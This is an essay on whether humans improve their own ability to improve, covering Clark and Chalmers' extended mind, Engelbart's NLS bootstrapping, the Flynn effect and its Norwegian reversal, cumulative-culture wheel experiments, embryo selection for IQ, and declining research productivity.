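In their main example, Clark and Chalmers compare two people. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook he carries. He looks up the address and sets off too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does the same job for him as the memory does for her.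 They say that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

The argument covers Otto's notebook but not every reference book, because Otto always has the notebook with him, can find things in it easily, and trusts it without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this is necessary. The plain tutor in Turkey would not meet these conditions, because pupils had it for only a few hours and could not rely on its answers. A phone that someone has used for years to store addresses might meet them.

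Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a close connection to a mind does not make something part of it. That is true, but Clark and Chalmers can reply that their argument depends on what the notebook does for Otto, not merely on its connection to him. A stronger objection is that the notebook does not do what memory does. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argued in 2008 that a person's beliefs adjust to one another. If Inga hears that the museum has moved to Queens, she will immediately expect a longer journey and drop her plan to have lunch on 53rd Street. Otto can cross out the old address, but his notes about the route and the lunch will stay wrong until he finds and changes them.

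This objection seems convincing for paper notebooks, but it would be weaker for an AI assistant that kept all of a person's notes consistent as new information came in.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, a person who adopts such a tool improves their own mind, and taking it away is more like injuring them than revealing their true ability. Otherwise, the tool is part of the surrounding culture, like schools and libraries. Similarly, anyone who counts an AI agent's edits to its own tools and prompts as self-modification is treating the scaffold as part of the agent, much as Clark and Chalmers treat the notebook as part of Otto.

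But the argument is about where Otto's mind ends, and it does not settle who deserves credit for improving it. Otto did not invent paper or writing, so even if the notebook is part of his mind, most of the improvement came from other people. Having the notebook also does not make him any better at designing notebooks.

### Engelbart's plan to improve improvement

The engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted a group of people to build their own tools and use them to build better ones, as he proposed in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report he wrote at the Stanford Research Institute. His plan is probably the clearest human attempt at deliberate recursive improvement.

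Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their language, tools and methods of work. Testing people without their tools would have made little sense to him. He thought that changing one part of the system could change the others, and illustrated this by tying a pencil to a brick, which made writing slow and tiring. If all pencils were like that, he suggested, people would write less and might organise their thoughts differently. A computer that let them rearrange text instantly might have the opposite effect on their thinking.

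Engelbart's plan was recursive because the researchers developing the tools would be the first to use them. He proposed to start with computer programming. A better text editor would help the researchers write the next program sooner, and that program might help them with the one after. He called this strategy bootstrapping. In later work he distinguished an organisation's ordinary activity, its efforts to improve that activity, and its efforts to get better at improving. He thought most organisations neglected the third, the one that makes improvement recursive.

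Engelbart's laboratory built a computer system called NLS with money from NASA, the Air Force and ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The staff wrote their programs and reports in NLS and used it to develop the system further. In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated it to a large audience in San Francisco. He used a mouse, which he and his colleague Bill English had developed, to edit text on a screen and follow links between documents. He also worked on a shared document with a colleague about 30 miles away, whom the audience could see by video.

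These inventions were decades ahead of most people's experience of computers. It is harder to say whether the bootstrapping worked, because the laboratory did not measure whether each improvement to NLS made the next one easier, and no similar group worked on the same problems with ordinary tools. Better tools may have sped up the work, but a talented staff and generous funding may have too.

The process did not sustain itself. NLS was powerful but hard to learn, and its designers expected users to master a five-key keypad as well as the mouse. In the early 1970s several of Engelbart's colleagues left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto. ARPA's support declined, and in 1977 the institute sold the system to Tymshare. Although better software could help the staff write programs, the laboratory still needed money and people.

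The inventions were much more successful than the laboratory. Xerox and later Apple made the mouse and the graphical screen simple enough for ordinary users, and links between documents became the basis of the web. Programmers now use software to write better software, though few set out to follow Engelbart's plan. Tools can keep accumulating this way across groups and generations, even after their inventors stop working together.

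## Test scores and transmission experiments across generations

Every generation grows up with the tools, schools and ideas that earlier ones left behind. If these make minds more able, and not just better equipped, people born later should do better on the same mental tests, and for most of the twentieth century they did.

### The Flynn effect

Test makers reset the average IQ to 100 whenever they revise a test, which hides any change in the population, but researchers can measure it by having people also take an older version. Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber* recounts that in 1984 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, reported a 14-point rise in American scores between 1932 and 1978. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect.

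Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, pooled 271 samples covering almost 4 million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013.

| What the tests measured | Average gain per decade, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence, such as continuing a series of numbers | 4.1 |
| Spatial ability, such as mentally rotating a cube | 3.0 |
| Full test batteries | 2.8 |
| Crystallised intelligence, such as vocabulary and general knowledge | 2.1 |

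The gain on full test batteries adds up to about 29 points, or two standard deviations. Taken at face value, this means the average person of 1909 would have an IQ of about 71 by 2013 standards, close to the level at which doctors consider diagnosing intellectual disability. That is hard to believe of the people who built the first aeroplanes and ran the railways. Flynn at first thought the gains were too large to be real increases in intelligence, and later suggested that people had improved at a particular kind of abstract problem-solving.

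The rise was also uneven. Scores on full test batteries went up by less than a point per decade in the early twentieth century, then by about 7 points per decade from the 1920s to 1935. The rate fell to 2 points around the Second World War, recovered to 3, and has been about 2.3 since the mid-1970s. Gains in crystallised intelligence had almost stopped by the late 1980s.

### Proposed causes

Longer schooling may explain part of the rise in scores, since natural experiments suggest that each extra year adds between one and five IQ points. It also seems to matter late in life. Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig (2026), in *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations*, compared Europeans over 50 who joined a survey at different times between 2005 and 2022. Later recruits scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on naming animals in a minute, but this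 and other gains shrank substantially once the researchers adjusted for age and education. Schooling cannot be the whole explanation, though, because scores also rose among children too young for school. More schooling should also raise knowledge more than reasoning, but reasoning scores rose more.

Better food and fewer infections could explain the gains in young children. The brain uses up to 87% of a newborn's energy, so a baby who is underfed or fighting an infection has less left for brain growth. Iodised salt and the removal of lead probably helped too, but most countries restricted lead only after the 1970s, when scores had already been rising for decades. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Danish gains from the 1950s to the 1980s were largest among low scorers, as we would expect if much of the improvement came from repairing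 deficits. These changes don't explain why adults gained more than children on tests of reasoning and spatial ability.

Several other explanations can account for only part of the rise:

- Television and computer games might train people to reason about images, but the fastest gains came before either was common. Scores in rural Kenya also rose by about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998, where few people had such screens.
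- People may guess more readily on multiple-choice tests than they used to. This does raise scores, but many of the vocabulary and knowledge tests leave little room for guessing.
- Marriage between less closely related people might have improved children's genes, but simulations put the benefit at no more than about 3 points in 50 years.

Flynn and the economist William Dickens proposed a feedback loop called the social multiplier. Suppose office work starts to require slightly more abstract reasoning. People who get better at it make the workplace more demanding for their colleagues, who then improve too and raise the demands again. A small initial change could then have a large effect. This would be recursive improvement across a whole society, but nobody has tested the theory directly. If the loop exists, the slowdown since the 1970s suggests that each round adds less than the one before.

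Pietschnig and Voracek favour a broader account, in which safer and healthier surroundings lead people to have fewer children, to have them later, and to invest more in developing particular abilities. This account fits the data, but it allows causes to differ between countries and one cause to make up for the absence of another, so it is hard to think of a pattern of scores that would refute it. The rise in scores probably comes from a mixture of better health, more schooling and more practice with abstract problems, but nobody knows the proportions.

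### Whether the tests measure the same thing

Comparing cohorts is fair only if two people of equal ability, one born in 1930 and the other in 1980, can expect the same score on each part of the test. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. It fails if a word on the vocabulary test has gone out of use, or if the later cohort has seen similar puzzles at school.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined five sets of results, three of them from the Netherlands. An increase in the underlying abilities could not explain the whole pattern of gains in any of the five. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a newer meta-analysis of more than 3,000 score changes up to 2025, separates over 30 kinds of ability. The changes range from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, and failures of measurement invariance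 limit what researchers can conclude from them.

Researchers often add that the gains are not in general cognitive ability, because they are largest on the tests least closely related to it. Pietschnig and Voracek's evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because they assumed rather than measured how closely each test was related to general ability. They took the relationship to be strongest for crystallised tests and weakest for fluid ones, so their finding mostly restates that fluid scores rose faster. In data from an American twin study, *To g or Not to g?* found no clear division between fluid and crystallised gains on individual tests.

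Some recent comparisons pass the invariance check. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 on a test that worked the same way throughout. The correlations between abilities weakened slightly over that period, though the change could be due to chance. People may therefore be growing more specialised as well as better at some tasks. The century's rise in scores probably includes real improvements in several skills, but the number of IQ points gained is a poor measure of how much more intelligent people became.

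### Falling scores in Norway

In Norway, the average IQ of conscripts rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Some researchers suspected that less able parents were having more children, and that better schools and health had hidden the genetic effect on scores until then.

Comparing brothers can test whether average scores fall because less able families have more sons. If so, the decline should appear between families but not between full brothers, since a younger brother does not on average inherit worse genes than an older one. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) applied this reasoning to three decades of conscripts, all with Norwegian-born parents. Scores rose by 0.20 points a year within families and 0.18 across them, then fell by 0.33 points a year within families and 0.34 across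 them.

That close agreement depends on adjustments that Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) describe in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, their own account of the study. A simpler analysis, allowing only for birth order and year of birth, found a much smaller decline within families than across them. The researchers then also allowed for the fact that brothers of unusually high scorers tend to score closer to the average, that the disadvantage of being born later in a family can change over time, and that low-scoring men were increasingly missing from the records. Even the simpler analysis found the same rise, turning point and fall among brothers, so changes in the country's gene pool cannot be the main cause.

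Comparing brothers does not show what changed in their environment. Bratsberg and Rogeberg leave open several causes, including worse schooling, different media and poorer health. The test may also have become outdated. Norway has used the same one since 1954, and Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the rise in scores came mainly from puzzles with figures, that the fall came from the parts on words and arithmetic, and that neither reflected a change in general ability. A vocabulary test from 1954 gets harder as its words fall out of use, so it would be slightly harder for a younger brother than for an older one. The resulting gap between their scores would look like the effect of a worse environment.

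Outdated tests cannot explain every recent fall in scores. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that students' scores for reasoning with figures fell by about 5 points per decade on a test that passed the check for invariance. Most of the drop came before 2018, so the pandemic cannot be the main cause. American results are mixed. Flynn and a colleague found that scores were still rising at the old rate up to 2014, while a later study found that scores for most abilities were flat or falling.

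### Cumulative culture

Rising test scores are a small part of what changed between generations. People also inherited better tools and methods, which can improve even if nobody's ability does. In this process, which anthropologists call cumulative culture, people copy what worked for their predecessors, drop some of what did not, and add changes of their own, until they have techniques that no individual could have invented alone. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* calls this retention of useful changes the ratchet effect, and notes that it seems to be one of the main differences between humans and other animals with traditions, such as chimpanzees.

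Cultural transmission may work without much understanding. Many varieties of manioc, a root crop, contain enough cyanide to poison people who eat them unprocessed. Communities have passed down multi-step methods for making manioc safe, and the people who follow them often cannot explain what each step does.

Researchers imitate this process in the laboratory with transmission chains, in which one person makes something, the next sees the result and tries to improve on it, and so on. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews chains in which people made paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets. Designs were more likely to keep improving when people could teach or talk to each other, and when groups were larger or partly connected. But teaching is not always necessary. In the basket experiment, *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people working alone made usable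 baskets at the first attempt and better ones on later attempts, apparently by reasoning about what would hold together.

### The wheel experiment

In an experiment published in 2019, the anthropologist Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a design could improve along a chain of people without their understanding of it improving. They gave students in Lille a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each. The students had to make the wheel roll down a sloping track, about a metre long, as quickly as possible. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which allowed 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements.

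The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its balance. The moment of inertia is how hard the wheel is to set spinning, and it is lower when the weights are close to the centre. Balance affects the start. If the top and right-hand weights sit further out than the others, the wheel is heavier on the side that is about to fall and starts faster. But moving weights outwards also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best design is a compromise between the two.

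The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Part of each student's pay depended on how well the next person did, which gave them a reason to pass on good arrangements. After their five attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would tie.

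The designs improved a great deal. By their last attempt, the first students in the chains had wheels that took about 29 seconds, and the fifth students' wheels took about 25, which closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first students' speed and the highest possible speed. Understanding did not improve, as the first students got 4.6 of the ten predictions right and the fifth students got 4.5, when guessing would give 3.3. The estimate is not exact, but a gain of more than about one question over the whole chain is unlikely.

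In another 14 chains, students could also write a theory of how the wheel worked, in up to 340 characters, for the next person. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before, and understanding again hardly changed, though the last students in these chains did slightly better. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 theories that students received, six covered both inertia and balance, 32 covered just one of these, and 18 covered neither.

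The partial theories changed what people tried. Students who had read that weights should be near the centre mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they had little chance to discover that an unbalanced wheel could start faster. They did better than other students on questions about inertia and worse on questions about balance. Students who had read only about balance showed the opposite pattern. A theory can therefore help people understand one part of a problem while discouraging them from exploring the rest.

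The wheel design got better, but the improvement was not recursive. The fifth student started from a better design than the first but was no better at designing wheels.

### Objections to reading history from a wheel

The result may not be robust. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites another experiment with the same framework, in which understanding did help people improve the design. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* examines how two groups using versions of the wheel reached opposite views of technological progress. If small differences in procedure can reverse the conclusion, neither version reliably shows what happened over thousands of years.

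The experiment also tested only chains of students, so nobody knows how well one person would have done with 25 attempts. The designs may have improved more because of the number of attempts than because they were handed down. In real history, handing down knowledge matters because people die, but the laboratory chains do not show that it has any further advantage.

The students also had unusually good information, because a computer timed every run and passed on the exact arrangement and speed. A bow maker cannot easily tell whether a good shot came from the new design, the wood or the archer, and may copy the wrong feature. But a real bow has far more variables than the wheel, which makes it harder both to understand and to improve. The students tended to place the wheel's weight towards the top right, where it helps, so they had useful intuitions that the questions about pairs of wheels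 may not have fully captured.

A more basic objection is that the task never changed. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people can copy a method without knowing why it works, but only while circumstances stay the same. If the usual material runs out, someone who knows what each step is for can find a substitute. A correct theory might have helped the wheel builders much more if the track had become steeper or the weights heavier partway along the chain.

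The experiment makes it plausible that people could perfect bows and kayaks with little understanding of mechanics. It is less relevant to technologies such as nuclear reactors, which depend on theory from the start and which people could not have developed by making small changes to earlier devices.

### Choosing an embryo

Parents can try to produce a more intelligent successor by selecting among embryos. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and usually transfer one embryo at a time. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score for intelligence, which adds up the tiny estimated effects of a very large number of genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

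The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is roughly

gain = Eₙ × 15 × r / √2

Here r is the correlation between the score and IQ in the general population, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. Eₙ is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos typically lies above the average, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The formula divides by √2 because scores among embryos from the same parents have about half the variance of scores among unrelated people.

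The table shows the result in IQ points for scores that explain different shares of the variation in IQ. This share is the square of the score's correlation with IQ (r²), so a score that explains 10% has a correlation of 0.32.

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 |

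Each additional embryo adds less to the gain. Going from 10 embryos to 100 increases it by only about 60%, and few couples get even 10. In the film *Gattaca*, a geneticist offers a couple four embryos and tells them they could conceive naturally a thousand times without getting such a result. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* points out that choosing among four typical embryos could not achieve this alone.

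In a realistic case, a couple has ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variation, and the formula gives a gain of 5.2 points. But many embryos do not lead to a birth. If only half of the ten would, transferring them in order of score amounts to choosing the best of five, and the gain falls to 3.9 points.

The score is also likely to predict less well within a family. Researchers build these scores by comparing unrelated people, whose genes are partly linked to how their parents raised them. That link doesn't help in choosing between embryos that would grow up in the same home. If the correlation is a third lower within families, the gain is about 2.6 points.

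Siblings differ by around 12 points on average. With a gain of 2.6 points, the chosen child would outscore a sibling from a randomly chosen embryo about 57% of the time, compared with 50% without selection.

### What companies offer

American companies now sell such predictions. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits such as height, eye colour and intelligence. The company's model projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*.

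The 14.3-point figure is presumably the gap between the highest and lowest predictions. If so, the gain over a random embryo is half that, about 7 points, before accounting for embryos that do not lead to a birth. Even that gain would require a score that explains about 19% of the variation in IQ and works as well within families as between them. If 14.3 points were instead the gain over an average embryo, the score would have to explain about 77% of the variation, which is close to the highest estimates of how much of it is genetic.

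Many people seem open to screening embryos for non-medical traits. In a survey described in Dolan (2026), *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, 61% were willing to do so. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

### Scientific and ethical objections

Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations have called the companies' promises "premature and reckless" and that scientists disagree among themselves. According to *Foretelling the Future*, most of the evidence comes from models rather than from children born after selection. The scores also work best for people who resemble those in the original studies, who were mostly of European descent. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* notes that the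 scores are much more useful for describing populations than for predicting what will happen to one person.

The evidence is little better for disease. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, found that choosing the lowest-risk embryo could help considerably more than just discarding the highest-risk ones. *What's the use?*, a commentary on that work by Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), nonetheless concluded that selection on traits influenced by many genes has few benefits. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* examined scores for breast cancer and found mostly modest differences between embryos. It does not support using such screening on its own in routine care.

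Couples having IVF must choose an embryo anyway, so there is a fair argument for using even a weak prediction when the embryos are otherwise equally promising. The argument is much weaker if a couple passes over the embryo most likely to lead to a birth, or goes through IVF only to select for intelligence, since collecting eggs is unpleasant and carries medical risks. Selection may also have side effects, because variants that raise one trait can affect others.

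Some ethical objections do not depend on how well the scores work. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) argues that companies such as Herasight pressure parents to make their children compete from the start of life. A child might also feel bound to live up to a prediction their parents paid for. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) warns that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. With gains as small as 2.6 points, rich children would benefit much less from selection than from their parents' money, but the inequality would grow if the scores improved.

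### Twenty-five years per generation

Selecting an embryo gives less opportunity to test the result beforehand than most ways of building a successor. Parents can compare predictions before they choose, but the child's abilities become clear only over many years, and the choice can't be reversed. The children whose parents selected embryos for intelligence are still far too young to show how they will do as adults.

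A human generation takes about 25 years. If embryo selection raised the average IQ of each generation by 2.6 points, the average would rise by about 10 points in a century. The Flynn effect raised IQ scores by about 7 points in 25 years without embryo selection. The process could be recursive, since selected children might grow up to develop better polygenic scores for selecting their own children. But a gain of 2 or 3 IQ points would make little difference to that research, and unselected people would already have had 25 years to improve the polygenic scores.

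Some researchers have suggested avoiding the wait between generations by growing eggs and sperm from a selected embryo's cells, combining them into new embryos and selecting again, repeating the process several times before anyone is born. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown in the laboratory, but nobody has done so with humans. Even if the technique worked, each round would make the embryos less genetically similar to the people whose data researchers used to develop the score, so the score's predictions would become less reliable.

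### What each generation inherits

Only embryo selection changes what children inherit biologically. Genetic advantages don't have to be taught or maintained, but each parent passes on a random half of their genes, so even someone carefully selected as an embryo will not reliably pass on the whole advantage.

The rise in test scores depended on surroundings that each generation had to recreate. Norwegian boys born in 1975 scored higher than those born in 1962, but not because of better genes, and their advantage did not carry over to the boys born after them.

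Know-how also has to pass from person to person, but each child does not have to start from nothing. The fifth student in a wheel chain began with a design that had taken four others 20 attempts. Know-how is also the clearest case of something inherited that can speed up its own growth, although the wheel experiment found no sign of this. A more accurate lathe helps people make the next lathe, and a published measurement saves others from repeating it.

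## Economic records of research institutions

A published measurement is useful to later researchers only if somebody keeps a copy and somebody else checks it. Universities, journals, companies and government laboratories do much of this work, which lets people build on the results of strangers. Economists have tried to measure how much progress these institutions make for a given amount of effort.

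### What an institution adds to its members

One thing research institutions add to individual ability is division of labour. In 2015 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, measured the mass of the Higgs boson in a paper with 5,154 authors. Some had built detectors and others had written software to sort the collisions, and probably none could have done the whole job alone.

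Written records let work outlive the people who did it, and any number of people can use a written idea at once. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* illustrates the second point with a car factory. An owner who wants to double production needs twice as many workers and machines, but can reuse the designs and the idea of an assembly line for free. The economist Paul Romer won a Nobel prize for using this property of ideas to explain long-run economic growth.

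Institutions also organise criticism and replication, which matter because people are poor judges of their own improvement. The pupils in Turkey didn't notice that the plain AI tutor had left them worse prepared for the exam. Hopes that working-memory training would raise intelligence faded only after other laboratories repeated the experiment and mostly found no such effect. These checks still miss many errors. In a project that reported in 2015, a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published experiments. Nearly all the originals had given statistically significant results, but only about 36% of the repeats did.

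Finally, institutions can pay for work that may bring no benefit for years. Few individuals could have afforded the ACTIVE trial of cognitive training, which was still producing results more than two decades after it began.

### Research productivity

Research productivity is the rate of progress in a field divided by the research effort spent on it:

research productivity = growth rate / research effort

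Suppose 10 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% in one year, and a generation later the same annual gain takes 40 researchers. Yield is growing at the same rate, but research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

Economists usually measure a whole economy's progress by total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and equipment cannot explain. If a bakery with the same staff and ovens bakes 102 loaves instead of 100, its productivity has risen by 2%. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) applied the same approach to particular industries, using a measure of progress suited to each.

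Their best-known case is the microchip. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity called Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues put the growth rate at a steady 35% a year. To measure effort, they added up the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms and divided it by the wages of skilled workers, which gives a rough number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold. If effort in 1971 counts as 1, then research productivity was

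35 / 1 = 35 in 1971

35 / 18 ≈ 1.9 in 2014

Each unit of effort therefore produced about 94% less growth than before. To keep Moore's law going, firms had to double their effort roughly every ten years.

Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in farming. From 1969 to 2009, the yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5% a year, while research effort on them rose between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. The fall in research productivity looks much like the one for chips, but chips improved far more overall.

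| | Chip density, 1971–2014 | Crop yields, 1969–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Total improvement | About 3 million-fold | About 1.8-fold |
| Rise in research effort | 18-fold | 6-fold to 24-fold |
| Rise in effort for each doubling of the result | 14% | 8-fold to 40-fold |

The last row, derived from the other two, is the more useful comparison. Chip designers achieved over 20 doublings with an 18-fold rise in effort, while crop scientists achieved less than one with a similar rise. Research productivity can therefore fall sharply whether progress is very rapid or very slow.

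*Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) reports that, on Bloom and colleagues' figures, research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjustment for inflation. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attributes this fall to good ideas becoming harder to find. Some of it must have other causes, because since 1962 the United States has required much stronger proof that drugs work.

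### Objections to the measure

The size of the decline depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* responds to an early version of the chip study, which found a 25-fold rise in researchers. By then chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as many transistors as the first. Measured by transistors added, each researcher was achieving over a million times as much as at the start.

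Neither way of counting is simply correct. Percentages are natural for incomes, which compound, but less obviously so for chips. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods, points out that researchers often have no clear reason to prefer a quantity to its logarithm. The problem would be worse for intelligence, because a percentage gain in IQ has no clear meaning.

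Another objection is that growth can slow for reasons unrelated to ideas. If scientists breed excellent new seeds and farmers don't buy them, yields will stagnate and the scientists will look unproductive. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by counting patents. It uses records of American firms from 1977 onwards and finds that patents per dollar of research and development rose. Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, also rose per dollar. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this link did not weaken over time. Growth from other sources declined, perhaps because firms were benefiting less from one another's ideas. *Asterisk* suggests that markets have become worse at shifting business to the most innovative firms.

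This is good evidence that American firms have not become worse at producing patents, but weaker evidence against declining research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it. Asterisk puts the rise in patents per dollar at about 50% since 1977, but the total number of patents has grown by more. The patent office issued its four-millionth patent at the end of 1976 and its ten-millionth in 2018, a 2.5-fold rise. Each dollar therefore produced 1.5 times as many new patents, but only 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6 times as much percentage growth in the total, a 40% fall. This calculation is rough, since the total includes expired and foreign-owned patents, but it suggests that part of the disagreement is about what "harder" means. The fall is still much smaller than the three halvings in about 40 years implied by the estimate for the whole economy.

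Patents are also an uncertain measure of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. Many important ideas never become patents, and changes in the law can make firms patent more without inventing more. The argument about markets also explains little about the microchip case, where density is an engineering result that firms achieved and sold.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) examined American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that research had become better at raising a firm's productivity. The gains also seemed to become obsolete sooner, as rivals developed something newer. Each firm might therefore have good reason to spend more on research, even though part of that spending only takes business from rivals.

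Research effort is also difficult to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs came from different kinds of research. If a field benefits from research that nobody counted, its measured productivity will be wrong. New researchers may also be less suited to the work than existing ones. Fort and colleagues describe a study by Ekerdt and Wu in which this makes average productivity fall for a while as research expands, even though ideas are no harder to find.

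### An equation for new ideas

Economists often describe research with an equation that the economist Charles Jones, one of the researchers on the microchip study, introduced in 1995. In one common form it is

new ideas per year = θ × I^λ × A^φ

Here I is research effort and A is the stock of existing ideas, which is usually measured by something such as chip density or total factor productivity. θ is a constant that sets the scale.

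The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the output of ideas rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, they produce only about 1.4 times as many, perhaps because several teams make the same discovery.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, existing ideas help on balance, as when a microscope leads to discoveries in biology. If φ is negative, they hinder on balance, because people have already found the easy ideas. If φ is zero, the two effects cancel out.

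Suppose effort stays constant and a field with 100 ideas produces 10 new ones a year, a growth rate of 10%. Once it has 400 ideas, the number of new ones it produces each year depends on φ.

| φ | New ideas per year at 400 | Growth rate | Growth compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 80 | 20% | Faster |
| 1 | 40 | 10% | Steady |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5% | Slower |
| 0 | 10 | 2.5% | Slower |
| −0.5 | 5 | 1.25% | Slower |

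In the row for 0.5, improvement is recursive, but growth still slows in percentage terms. Existing ideas help people find more new ones each year, but the yearly number only doubles when the stock quadruples. With constant effort, growth speeds up only if φ is above 1. Romer's original theory assumed that φ was exactly 1, which allows steady growth forever.

More effort can make up for a lower φ. If φ is 0.5 and λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers by the time the field has 400 ideas raises the yearly total to 40 new ideas and brings growth back to 10%. The ideas might pay for these extra researchers by making the economy richer. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) distinguishes this indirect effect from the direct help that existing ideas give to research. Even when the direct effect is too weak to sustain growth, the two effects together may be strong enough.

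When research effort grows at a steady rate and φ is below 1, the growth rate of progress eventually settles at the growth rate of effort multiplied by λ / (1 − φ). Erdil and colleagues use this multiplier to summarise the returns to research. For microchips, effort grew by about 6.7% a year and density by 35%, so the multiplier is about 5. For crops it is 0.2 to 0.3. If λ is 1, φ is about 0.8 for chips and between −2 and −4 for crops. So even for chips, the best case Bloom and colleagues report, existing ideas did not help enough to keep growth steady without more effort.

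These values are uncertain because both exponents cannot be calculated from a single ratio. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews of published estimates. One found slightly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, and the other found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra effort. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to data themselves, they often could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort makes no difference. Since nobody believes that, the data are probably too noisy to settle the values.

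### The burden of knowledge

Research might become less productive even if the remaining problems were no harder, because people have to learn more before they can work on them. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the equation) called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. Each new physicist has to learn physics from scratch, and the more physicists have discovered, the longer it takes to catch up. New physicists can study for longer, or specialise in a narrower subject and rely on colleagues for the rest.

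Researchers seem to have done both. Jones found that the average age at first patent among American inventors rose by more than half a year per decade in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Over the same period, the average team grew by about 17% per decade, and inventors became less likely to switch fields. In separate work, he found that Nobel prizewinners and other famous inventors made their major contributions about six years later in life at the end of the century than at its start.

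Longer training alone explains little of the 18-fold fall in research productivity. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses only an eighth of their working life. Narrow expertise may reduce productivity more, since members of a team spend time explaining things to each other and can miss connections that one well-informed person would see. Teams may also have grown for other reasons, such as expensive equipment and easier travel. And knowledge can get easier to learn as teachers find better ways to explain it. Calculus was at the frontier of mathematics in the 1670s, and many teenagers now learn it at school.

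Thorstad describes the other explanation by comparing research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. The difference between the two explanations matters when inferring the limits of machines from those of people. The burden of knowledge comes from the way humans learn, so it would weigh much less on a mind that could copy what an expert knows, but copying would not make the remaining discoveries any easier.

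### Whether groups have an ability of their own

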